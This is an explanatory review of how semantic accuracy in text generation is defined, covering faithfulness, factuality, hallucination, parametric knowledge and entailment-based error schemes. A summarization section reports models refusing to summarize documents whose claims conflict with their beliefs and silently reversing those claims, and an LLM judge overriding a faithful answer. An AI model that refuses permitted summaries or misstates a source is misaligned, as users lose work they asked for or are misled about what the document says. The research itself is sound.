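# Faithfulness and Hallucination as Definitions of Semantic Accuracy in Text Generation Without External Knowledge

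## What is semantic accuracy, and what does a model without external knowledge have to go on?

Natural language generation (NLG) is the branch of computing that studies programs that write in a human language. Semantic accuracy, one of the qualities researchers look for in the output, is the match between the content of a text and the content it should convey. It is separate from fluency, since a program can write a fluent sentence about a restaurant and get the cuisine wrong. As van Deemter (2024) remarks in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, fluency makes such errors worse because readers take a well-written falsehood more seriously than a clumsy one.

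The phrase "should convey" leaves open what makes a text accurate. One could call a text accurate because it matches the data it is based on, because it adds nothing to those data, or because it is true. For a short description of a restaurant, these three criteria usually lead to the same judgment. They lead to different judgments when the data are wrong or incomplete, and when there are no data, only the third can be applied.

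### From a record to a sentence

Data-to-text generation turns structured data into prose. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, mention weather forecasts written from numerical predictions and summaries of medical data for clinicians. Van Deemter works with something much smaller, a database entry with three facts about a restaurant called x:

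- Type(x) = Restaurant
- Food(x) = Italian
- Price(x) = Low

A good output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant". Each field has its word in the sentence, and the sentence contains nothing else.

A programmer can get this result with a template that has gaps for the price, the food and the type. Such systems are laborious to build but safe. Thomson and colleagues note that factual errors in these systems come from bugs in the code or mistakes in the source data. *Accuracy in Neural Text Generation* (Dušek, 2021) describes how neural systems work instead. The program flattens the record into a line of text, and a neural network encodes that line as numbers, then produces the sentence word by word, choosing each word based on the record and the words so far. The network picks "affordable" because low prices and words like it went together in its training examples, not because a rule ties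 the word to the price field. According to Dušek, such systems are very fluent but offer no guarantee of accuracy.

The E2E NLG Challenge of 2017–18 was a public competition on restaurant records like the one above. It drew 17 systems, 12 of them neural, and the only fully accurate one used hand-written templates. Errors in the training data were partly responsible. Crowd workers had written the example sentences, some of them from pictures, and when Dušek and his colleagues compared the sentences with the records, about 40% contained at least one error. The researchers corrected the records to fit the sentences and retrained a basic neural generator. Its slot error rate (roughly, the share of fields that the output drops, invents or gets wrong) fell from 15.94% to 0.97%, so most of the generator's errors had come from its training examples. Even when given a complete record, a neural system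 also draws on what it learned in training.

Summarization works the same way, with a document as the source. The model might receive a three-page review of x and produce a few sentences. Van Deemter points out that the logic differs slightly, because a summary should follow from its document but the document need not follow from its summary. The summary should contain only the important parts. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" may be a good summary of the review even if it omits the wine list. Texts generated from large data sets also have to leave things out. Thomson and colleagues observe that a 300-word basketball report cannot convey a thousand statistics.

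### Faithful, factual, hallucinated, omitted

Four terms recur in this literature, and the restaurant is enough to tell them apart.

Faithfulness is how well a text agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Factuality is how well it agrees with the real world. Hallucination is content that the reference does not support. The reference is whatever one judges the claim against, which may be the source, the world, the training data or the model's own knowledge. Omission is leaving out information that is in the source.

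In "x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant", the word "vegetarian" is a hallucination relative to the source because the record has no entry for vegetarian food. The sentence is still factual if the restaurant serves no meat. The sentence "x is an Italian restaurant" omits the price. If the owner doubled the prices last month and nobody updated the database, the original sentence, "x is an affordable Italian restaurant", is faithful to the record but false.

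Papers define hallucination and faithfulness differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition of hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates correctness, meaning agreement with verifiable facts, from faithfulness, and also counts a text as unfaithful if it omits critical elements of its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that nobody should allege a hallucination without first specifying the reference world. This is a good rule because, without it, two people can disagree about the vegetarian restaurant when one is checking the text against the database and the other against the restaurant itself.

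### What a model keeps in its parameters

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The finished model has no table of restaurants to consult. Researchers call the information it retains from training, which is stored in the weights, parametric knowledge.

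Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store in a controlled experiment. They defined a piece of knowledge as a triple of name, attribute and value, the same form as the restaurant record (x, food, Italian). They invented people, gave each of them six attributes such as a birth date and an employer, turned the triples into short English biographies with varied wording, and trained models from scratch on those biographies alone. From each model's accuracy, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

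A value drawn evenly from D possibilities takes log₂ D bits to record. The invented birth dates came from 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so each takes about 16 bits. A birth city, one of 200, takes a little under 8. The city where a person works takes no additional bits because it follows from the employer. Excluding the name, the attributes of one invented person take about 47 bits in total.

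Allen-Zhu and Li found that well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of model sizes and kinds of data. At that rate, one person's attributes take up about two dozen parameters, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. With some further training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also answer a direct question about a birthday or compare two birthdays, which shows that the storage is not word-for-word copying.

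These figures assume favourable conditions, and ordinary training stores rare facts less efficiently. A model reached 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At 100 appearances, the figure dropped to about 1 bit. When the training data contained seven parts of worthless text for each part of useful text, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 appearances, though much less at 1,000.

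Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same pattern in models that people use. He reasons that a fact takes up space in a model if it can't be derived from other facts. Even if one can guess that an institution was founded in the last 500 years or so, storing the exact year still takes about 9 bits. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and put them to models of known size. Across 93 of these models, accuracy rose in step with the logarithm of the parameter count, and larger models could answer questions from more obscure grades. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, whereas reasoning skills do improve in newer models of a given size.

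Li also gives the example of a hacking contest that his university's Linux users' group runs every year. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but produced fake names for its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list nineteen genuine titles from the 2023 edition. As the GPT-4o case shows, a model can hold only part of a fact and still generate the rest word by word. It probably holds as little, or less, about an ordinary neighbourhood restaurant that appears on only a handful of web pages. "Italian" and "affordable" are fairly likely words to follow a restaurant's name whether or not the weights contain anything about that restaurant.

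### Two meanings of "no external knowledge"

A model without external knowledge can therefore be in either of two situations.

In source-given generation, the prompt contains a source, such as the record of x, and a request to put it into words. The model cannot search for anything more. In closed-book generation, the prompt contains only a question or an instruction. If a user asks what kind of food x serves and whether it is expensive, the model has to answer from its parameters. The model also uses its parameters in source-given generation, but there a reader can compare the output with the record.

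A model that is better than another at answering from a supplied document can be worse at answering from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), a set of tests from Google, measures both skills. One test supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens and instructs the model to answer from that document alone. Another asks 2,104 short factual questions with no document or search tool. The answers are all in Wikipedia, and the models had very likely seen them in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on the document test and 30.7% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The memory test includes only questions that five other models had all got wrong, so the scores shouldn't be compared across the two tests, but this selection does not as easily explain why the models' order reversed.

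### The two narrowings

The two definitions of semantic accuracy discussed here, faithfulness and then hallucination, come from a doctoral project in Prague. According to her university page, Patrícia Schmidtová began her PhD in computational linguistics at Charles University in March 2023, supervised by Ondřej Dušek, on semantic accuracy in natural language generation. In his 2021 slides, Dušek had already defined accuracy as correspondence between input and output.

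Schmidtová's thesis proposal, *Semantic Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (July 2023), calls a text semantically accurate if it "faithfully represents the underlying input data". She acknowledges that a text can be inaccurate by this definition and still be true of the world, but she prefers to judge it against the input, partly so that new data can override what a model retains from training. She lists three kinds of inaccuracy: added information that can't be inferred from the data, new relations between things the data mention, and omissions. She focuses on data-to-text generation and hopes to extend the work to summarization.

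Alexandr Rosen, of the university's Institute of the Czech National Corpus, reviewed a later version of the proposal. In *Review of Thesis Proposal*, dated 21 May 2024, he reports that the proposal restricts semantic accuracy "first to faithfulness and then to hallucination". He calls the arguments for these restrictions sound but does not repeat them. This later version is known here only through his review, so the reasoning has to come from Schmidtová's published papers and other people's work. The first restriction seems to set aside whether the text is true, and the second seems to set aside omission, which the 2023 proposal had still counted. Summarization had by then become one of the two main tasks, and a summary cannot avoid omission.

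Rosen thought the proposal had too many topics, and that its plans for explaining why models hallucinate fell short of answering its research question. He also asked for arguments to support the claim that it is doubtful anyone can fully solve the problem, since the cited paper did not seem to him to support it.

Schmidtová's wording also shows the first narrowing. In the proposal that Rosen read, she asks how to determine whether a text is "semantically accurate given its source data". In a position paper that September, she asks how to determine whether it is "faithful to its source data" (Schmidtová, 2024). She defines faithfulness there as adherence to a given set of inputs, and distinguishes it from factuality, the truth of a statement in the real world.

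*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the project, surveyed 64 studies in which people had judged hallucinations and found no consistent definition of the term. In the same year, Schmidtová, Dušek and Saad Mahamood studied short machine-written descriptions of hotels, again judging them by their faithfulness to the input data. They found that incorrect statements and statements that nobody could check carried the greatest business risk.

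Rosen describes the tasks in the proposal as data-to-text generation and summarization "without access to data outside the model". Both tasks come with a source, so he must mean that the model is given the source but has no search or retrieval. On its own, the phrase could also describe closed-book generation, where the model is given no source.

The slip is easy to make because the project's own motivation describes a different situation. Both versions of the proposal open by saying that a person who does not know the answer to a question should say "I do not know" and not make up a plausible lie. That person is answering closed-book, with no record to consult, but the definition of accuracy that follows requires a record. Rosen came close to identifying this gap when he wrote that he had expected the theoretical chapter to ask whether models "can be honest and admit they don't know".

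## Why judge a text against its source rather than against the truth?

Judging a text by its source sometimes means accepting a false sentence or rejecting a true one. Schmidtová acknowledges this, but gives three reasons for using the source anyway in her 2023 proposal and another in her 2024 paper. There is also a practical reason, which is that reading a source is much easier than finding out what is true. Some of these reasons support comparing a text with its source, but don't go as far as to justify defining accuracy that way.

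### The arguments for the source

One reason is that users should know about any departure from the data so that they can check it themselves. If a program describes a restaurant as vegetarian but the record doesn't, a checker can highlight the word, and a vegetarian can phone the restaurant before booking. Schmidtová designed her proposed evaluation method for this purpose. It would align phrases in the text with pieces of the data and flag any phrase left over. This is a good reason to detect departures, but it doesn't make them errors, since an addition can be true. The highlighting also misses mistakes copied from the record, because they match the data.

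Another reason is that what a model learns in training goes out of date. A model trained before an election has seen the old prime minister's name many times. If the input contains the new name, Schmidtová wants the model to follow the input over what it learned in training.

One argument for following the source is that it is more likely to be right than the model's memory, which is an argument about truth. Let s be the probability that the source is right about some fact and m the probability that the memory is right, and assume that their errors are independent. The probability that only the source is right is s(1 − m), and the probability that only the memory is right is m(1 − s). The difference is s − m, so following the source produces more true sentences whenever the source is more reliable. If s = 0.98 and m = 0.90, only the source is right about 9.8% of facts, and only the memory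 is right about 1.8%. A database updated this morning will usually be more reliable than the model's memory. An anonymous web page about a well-known fact may not be, and in that case the same argument favours the memory.

Task-oriented dialogue gives a different kind of reason. Some systems that book tables or look up trains explicitly track the state of the conversation, including what they have already told the user. Suppose such a system has to tell the user that a restaurant is cheap. It passes this message to a language model for wording and records that the user has been told the price. If the model writes "expensive" instead, the record is false, and the system's next steps depend on it. This is a failure even if the restaurant really is expensive. The argument therefore supports faithfulness without appealing to truth, but only for systems that keep such a record. It also applies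 to omissions, since leaving out the price would make the record false too.

In her 2024 paper, Schmidtová prefers faithfulness to factuality for dialogue systems because it measures whether users received the information they asked for. Whether faithfulness measures this depends on the request. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what the contract contains, including any mistakes. But if someone asks whether a restaurant is cheap, they want to know about the restaurant, and the database is only a means of finding out. If the database entry is out of date, a faithful answer doesn't give them that information.

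Checking a text against its source is more practical than checking it against the truth because it does not require a complete and current store of facts about the world. The record of x has three fields, which anyone can read in a few seconds. To decide whether x is affordable, one must at least see the current menu, and many claims in a news summary have no equivalent of a menu to check.

### The case for true additions

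Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, supplied the definition of faithfulness that Schmidtová uses. But they argued that hallucinations in a summary "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries", provided that the summary is factual given the document and background knowledge. Human summarizers use what they already know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to explain what that audience doesn't know.

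One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article doesn't give the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and a summary from an early GPT model both put it in 2016. The year is correct, and few readers would want an editor to remove it, but it is a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness.

Maynez and colleagues measured how common such additions were in summaries of 500 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They compared five summaries of each article, one by the journalist and four by neural systems. The systems were PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article; TConvS2S, a convolutional network; TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch; and BertS2S, a Transformer initialized with weights from BERT, a model already trained on general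 text.

Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs of article and summary. They marked any words that the article did not support, as intrinsic if the words misrepresented something in the article and as extrinsic if they added something absent from it. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the machine summaries with hallucinations were true. The results, as percentages of the 500 summaries from each system, were:

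| System | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Any hallucination | Hallucinated but true | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not judged | not judged |

Maynez and colleagues found that every system they tested hallucinated in more than 70% of its summaries. About 94% of the four systems' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, as were just under 90% of those from BertS2S, the only system with general pre-training. Tolerating true additions therefore made little difference in 2020. It raised the share of acceptable BertS2S summaries from 26.9% to 34.7%, and the other systems gained less. Maynez and colleagues argued for tolerance, but their results are decent practical support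 for the strict rule.

The journalists' row is harder for a defender of faithfulness to explain. By this standard, BBC journalists did slightly worse than BertS2S, although Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that what the journalists wrote was true. This happened because XSum uses the introductory sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the source, and the introductory sentence often contains a name or a date that the rest doesn't repeat. The systems trained on about 204,000 such pairs, from which they could learn that a summary contains details missing from the article, much as the restaurant generators in the E2E challenge learned from faulty examples. The journalists knew these details from reporting the story, but the systems had to fill the same places in the sentence with whatever was probable.

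### How many additions are true?

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) reports a very different figure for the same collection of articles, with about half of the added entities being true. Annotators checked 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries by BART, a newer pre-trained model. They traced 1,921 of these to the article. Another 441 were absent from the article but true, 421 were absent and untrue, and 55 misrepresented something in the article. In one case, the article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

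The two studies counted different things. Maynez and colleagues judged whether a whole summary was true, so one false detail was enough to fail the summary, along with any true additions in it. The passages their annotators marked averaged six to eight words, long enough to contain several claims. Cao and colleagues judged only entities, each one separately, so if a summary describes an invented quarrel between two real ministers, both names can still pass. But they were strict about evidence and counted an addition as untrue if a web search could neither prove nor disprove it. BART was also a better model than the four earlier systems, so some of the gap may be real progress, but the two studies can't show how much.

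No one seems to have repeated the 2020 measurement on models from 2025 or 2026, and the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to them. It comes from four small models that had learned from XSum to add details, three of which had no general pre-training. Current models retain far more facts, so a larger share of what they add about well-known people and events is probably true. There is less reason to expect this for obscure subjects, because even large models retain only fragments of information about them. The share must also depend on the documents being summarized. Cao and colleagues found that many of BART's true additions probably came from the XSum training articles rather than from its general pre-training. A model that summarizes a small company's internal reports has no similar set of related articles to draw on.

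About half of the entities added in the BART summaries were true, so an editor who deleted them all would have removed 441 true details along with 421 false ones. If the editor had kept them all, each would have had about an even chance of being false. The practical argument for judging against the source is strongest here, because keeping only the true ones requires knowing which they are. Cao and colleagues built a detector that works without looking anything up. It compares how probable an entity is with and without the article, and checks whether the entity appears in the article. When sorting entities into supported, true but added, and false, it found only 56% of the false ones. Simply checking whether an entity's words occur in the article was 93% accurate at telling supported entities from added ones.

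People can still disagree about what a source supports when they have it in front of them. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, annotators agreed less about which words the article supported (a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about truth (about 0.9). The tasks were not equally hard, however, since the first required a label on every word and the second a verdict on a sentence.

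A check against the source also avoids world knowledge only if the checker does. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, and *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home. The passage said yes and recommended sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil. A model repeated the passage, as instructed, and the expected answer was "Yes". GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator less (a Cohen's kappa of 0.79) than humans agreed with each other (0.90). The sample is small, but the problem undermines the practical argument that the judge needs no oracle, because it uses its own memory as one.

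### When the source is wrong

Take again the outdated record of x, with a low price that the owner has since doubled. A program asked for a sentence about x could produce any of these:

| Sentence | Agrees with the record? | True of the restaurant? |
|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant. | Yes | No |
| x is an expensive Italian restaurant. | No | Yes |
| x is an Italian restaurant. | Yes, but omits the price | Yes |
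| According to its database entry, x is an affordable Italian restaurant. | Yes | True of the entry, misleading about the restaurant |

When the recorded price is wrong, no plain statement about the price can be both true and faithful to the record. Leaving the price out avoids the conflict but omits the information most diners want. Attributing the price to the database makes the sentence a claim about the entry, which is true whatever x charges. A program could also add a separate note that the price may have changed. The note would not come from the record, but the reader could see what the record contains and where the program departs from it.

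In both the restaurant and prime minister examples, the input contains one thing and the model's parameters favour another. The input is out of date in the first example and the parameters are in the second, but the prompt may not show which. A model trained to correct its input whenever the two disagree will replace the restaurant's outdated price and write "expensive", but it will also replace the new prime minister with the old one.

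Probably the best reason to judge a text against its source has more to do with who can correct a mistake than with how often the source or the model is right. Suppose a database lists the wrong price for a restaurant. If the generated descriptions follow the record, whoever maintains the database can correct the price once, and every later description will be right. But if the price comes from the model's parameters, the restaurant's owner has no one to ask for a correction.

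The argument is weaker when nobody maintains the source, when the user can't see the source and takes the text as a statement about the world, or when the source is harmful. For example, a faithful summary of the toothache passage recommends motor oil. In other cases the reader needs the text to keep an error from the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that extracts notes from a medical consultation. The program should record the symptoms the patient reported, even if they conflict with medical knowledge, because the doctor needs to know what the patient said.

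### How far do models let the source win?

All this assumes that a model will follow its source if a developer wants it to. Researchers test this by giving a model a source that contradicts what it has probably learned. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from grade-school science and had a language model write several paragraphs of fabricated evidence for a wrong answer to each. For a question about why a tree branch floats, the passage said that wood is magnetic. The model being tested was told to use only the passage, so the faithful answer was that wood is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the fabricated passage, it gave the answer that the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People who tried a subset of the questions did so 95% of the time.

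*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that reviews this test, points out that developers train models primarily for accuracy about the world, so a task that rewards answering that wood is magnetic conflicts with most of their training. The 18 models in the test date from September 2024 or earlier. The true answer was also among the options, which must have made it harder to ignore.

Ming and colleagues also edited passages to remove the answer and told models to reply "unknown" in that case. Accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than on the original passages. A successor, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026), pairs each question with two passages, one that contains the answer and a minimally edited version that doesn't, so a model can't do well on both by always answering or always declining.

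Newer models can follow the text they are given almost perfectly, even when it is false. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions about subjects ranging from obscure to famous. For example, "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" came before a question asking who directed the film. With no further instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence in a second turn, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude, 84.0% for GPT-5.5 and 53.4% for DeepSeek V3. In this two-turn version, Claude switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the least-known subjects but 71.7% of the best-known, and GPT-5.5 for 94.6% and 71.0%.

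The wording of the request made the largest difference. On 100 of these questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence in view and changed only the instruction. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence:

| Model | "Based only on the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
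| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

This does not show that the problem of 2024 has gone away. The test used only one short sentence and a question that the sentence answered, mostly about films and books. Without any document, Claude answered 52% of the 450 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62%, so the models often had no correct answer for the sentence to override.

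In a harder test, Sun and colleagues first established what each model believed, keeping only beliefs it expressed consistently under several wordings. They then gave it longer passages that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored about 31 points lower if the passage was an implausible contradiction than if it agreed with the model. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, GPT-5.2 was still influenced by it, scoring 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Contradictions hardly mattered when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. So a model may quote a source correctly but revert to its own beliefs when it has to explain what the source means, which is closer to what a summary requires.

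*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the written version of a conference keynote, describes experiments on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues in which models resisted a contradicting passage more when the fact was one that changes over time, and this predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. One might expect the opposite, because the training data contain conflicting versions of such facts. If the finding holds for current models, they resist fresh input most on facts such as who is prime minister, where Schmidtová wanted that input to prevail.

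There is less evidence for tables, which are closer to data-to-text generation. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, altered table cells to contradict common knowledge and then asked for simple comparisons, using 20 questions per test. Claude Sonnet's answers followed the altered table 50–80% of the time, depending on the size of the alterations. When the model could call functions that read values from the table, the range rose to 80–90%. Adding the words "according to the table" did not solve the problem.

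Ren also built a system that accepts an answer only if Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can derive it from values that a separate tool has read from the table. This system followed the table every time. Ren doesn't guarantee that the table itself is correct, and excludes corrupted source data that pass a basic check, so an answer can be proven faithful to the table and still be false.

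Summarization gives the most worrying results. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of an institutional report. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. The researchers had 22 model versions from eight families summarize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in about 99% of cases when the claim matched its beliefs and in 66.7% when it didn't. Every model had such a gap, and this was the largest for a plain request. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models hold no firm belief, at least 86.6% of summaries were faithful.

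Asking the larger models to reason step by step before summarizing made their summaries less faithful. Only 10.3% of Claude's summaries of contradicting documents were faithful under this prompt. Claude often failed because it treated the document as satire or a thought experiment. Another language model graded the summaries, so the caution about judges applies here too, although Zahraei and colleagues report high agreement when they checked its labels.

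Part of the cause is how developers train models after the initial stage. Tulu 3 is a family of open models whose intermediate versions are public. On documents with claims about health, science and social groups that conflict with safety training, the 70-billion-parameter model was faithful 90.9% of the time after it had learned to imitate example answers. The next stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. After that stage, the model was faithful only 36.3% of the time, and 46.9% of its summaries reported the opposite of the document's claim without indicating the change. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that faithful summaries of harmful claims were marked as the worse answer in these pairs, and that the model generalized from those examples.

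All of these outputs count as unfaithful, but they affect readers differently. On the same kind of document, Claude refused to write a summary 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. A refusal is annoying, but the user knows that something is missing and can open the document. After a silent reversal, the user believes that the document supports a claim it denies. In 24.4% of cases, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, did better than either by writing a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer, so the reader learned both what the document claimed and that the claim needed checking.

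## In what ways can a text depart from its source?

An unfaithful text can contradict its source, as when a summary reverses a document's claim, or add to it, as when a description calls a restaurant "vegetarian" though its record doesn't. Researchers classify such errors using entailment, a notion from logic. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" entails "x is a restaurant", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a restaurant could serve sushi rather than Italian food.

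Entailment doesn't require either statement to be true. If x is now a bank, "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" is false, but it still entails "x is a restaurant". Faithfulness doesn't depend on truth either, so entailment is a suitable way to define it.

### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, count a text as correct if it mentions all the facts in the data and no others. That takes two checks:

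- Does the source entail the text? If not, the source could be true and the text false, so the text must contain something that the source doesn't support. This is a hallucination.
- Does the text entail the source? If not, the text could be true and the source false, so some of the source is missing from the text. This is an omission.

A text that passes both checks has the same content as its source. For the record of x, a text that adds "vegetarian" fails the first check, and one that leaves out the price fails the second. For tasks such as summarization, where the system has to leave out some of the source, Dušek and Kasner recommend running only the first check, unless the system has listed the facts it chose to include.

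### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Another common scheme leaves out omissions and divides hallucinations into two kinds. According to the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In one of the survey's examples, the source is a record that lists the Pickwick Hotel's price range as moderate. A sentence that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that places it in San Diego is extrinsic.

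The survey takes these categories partly from Maynez and colleagues, who instead called an error intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article and extrinsic if it added something that wasn't there. The two sets of definitions usually give an error the same label, but they give opposite labels to some of Maynez and colleagues' own examples, from summaries of the BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination.

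One system's summary described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely rival, as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because both Khan and the office of mayor appear in the article, but they note only that the article does not confirm the claim. A reader of the article alone couldn't rule out that Khan had once been mayor, so the error is extrinsic by the survey's wording. Another system's summary named the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". Maynez and colleagues class "Nigel" as extrinsic because it isn't in the article. But the article gives his first name as Zac, so "Nigel" contradicts the source and is intrinsic by the survey's wording.

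Maynez and colleagues' wording suits their aim of explaining why models fail. They suspected that intrinsic errors come from a poor understanding of the document and extrinsic ones from a model writing as if it had no document. The survey's wording is more useful to a reader who has the source, because they can use it to refute an intrinsic error but have to look elsewhere to check an extrinsic one. A percentage of "intrinsic hallucinations" means little unless the reader knows which definition the annotators used.

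### Four sentences about a restaurant

Van Deemter compared the schemes by applying them to four sentences that a program might write from the record of x:

| Sentence | Dušek and Kasner | *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* |
|---|---|---|
| x is an Italian restaurant. | Omission | No label |
| x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant. | Hallucination | Extrinsic |
| x is a vegetarian restaurant. | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic |
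| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant. | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic |

Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same labels to the sentence that calls x a vegetarian restaurant and the one that calls it Norwegian. Yet the record leaves open whether x is vegetarian and rules out that it is Norwegian, at least if a restaurant has only one cuisine. The survey's scheme separates these two sentences but gives the same label to "an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" and "a vegetarian restaurant", although the first keeps everything in the record and the second omits the cuisine and the price.

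### Van Deemter's synthesis

Van Deemter's solution is to ask both of Dušek and Kasner's questions and then, if the answer to both is no, to ask whether the source entails that the text is false. He also separates out texts that are true whatever the facts are (tautologies) and texts that can't be true at all (self-contradictions). The full classification is:

| Relation of text to source | Source entails text? | Text entails source? | Example |
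|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | Yes | Yes | x is an affordable Italian restaurant. |
| Too weak, normal case | Yes | No | x is an Italian restaurant. |
| Too weak, tautologous | Yes | No | x is Italian or not. |
| Too strong, normal case | No | Yes | x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant. |
| Too strong, self-contradictory | No | Yes | x is a vegetarian steak restaurant. |
| Logically independent | No | No | x is a vegetarian restaurant. |
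| Contradictory | No, it entails that the text is false | No | x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant. |

The classes also apply to numbers. If a weather record gives a temperature above 22 °C, then "above 21 degrees" is too weak, "above 23" is too strong, "below 25" is logically independent and "below 22" is contradictory. Thomson and Reiter's 2020 scheme sorts errors by the kind of expression that is wrong, and van Deemter thinks it would label all four as incorrect numbers.

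The older terms fit into this table. Setting aside self-contradictory texts, a text counts as an extrinsic hallucination in the survey's sense if it is too strong or logically independent of the source, and as an intrinsic one if it contradicts the source. A text counts as an omission if it is too weak, is logically independent of the source, or contradicts it.

Strictly speaking, the self-contradictory sentence "x is a vegetarian steak restaurant" omits nothing, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, including the whole record of x. Few readers would agree, since the sentence mentions neither Italian food nor the price, which a diner would want to know.

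Tautologies cause a more practical problem. Every source entails "x is Italian or not", so the sentence passes the check for hallucination but gives the reader no information. Maynez and colleagues point out a similar weakness in using entailment to score summaries. An article always entails its own first sentence, so a system could get a perfect score by copying that sentence. They still found entailment the best of the automatic measures they tried. Its scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with 0.20 for the best measure of word overlap with the journalist's summary.

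### Turning the logic into a program

No program can run these checks on ordinary English by formal proof, so Dušek and Kasner used a model trained for natural language inference (NLI). Such a model takes a premise and a hypothesis and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (called neutral). They used a publicly available version of RoBERTa that had been trained on a general collection of sentence pairs, and didn't train it further.

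Their worked example is a record with two facts about Blue Spice, that it is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The test runs as follows:

1. The program turns each fact into a sentence with a template. This gives "Blue Spice is a pub" and "Blue Spice is located in the riverside".
2. To find omissions, it uses the generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. The probability of entailment is 0.04 for the pub and 0.97 for the riverside. A fact passes if entailment is the most probable answer, so the program reports that the text omits the pub.
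3. To find hallucinations, it joins all the fact sentences into one premise and uses the whole text as the hypothesis. Entailment gets 0.11, so the program reports a hallucination. The culprit is the remark about kids.
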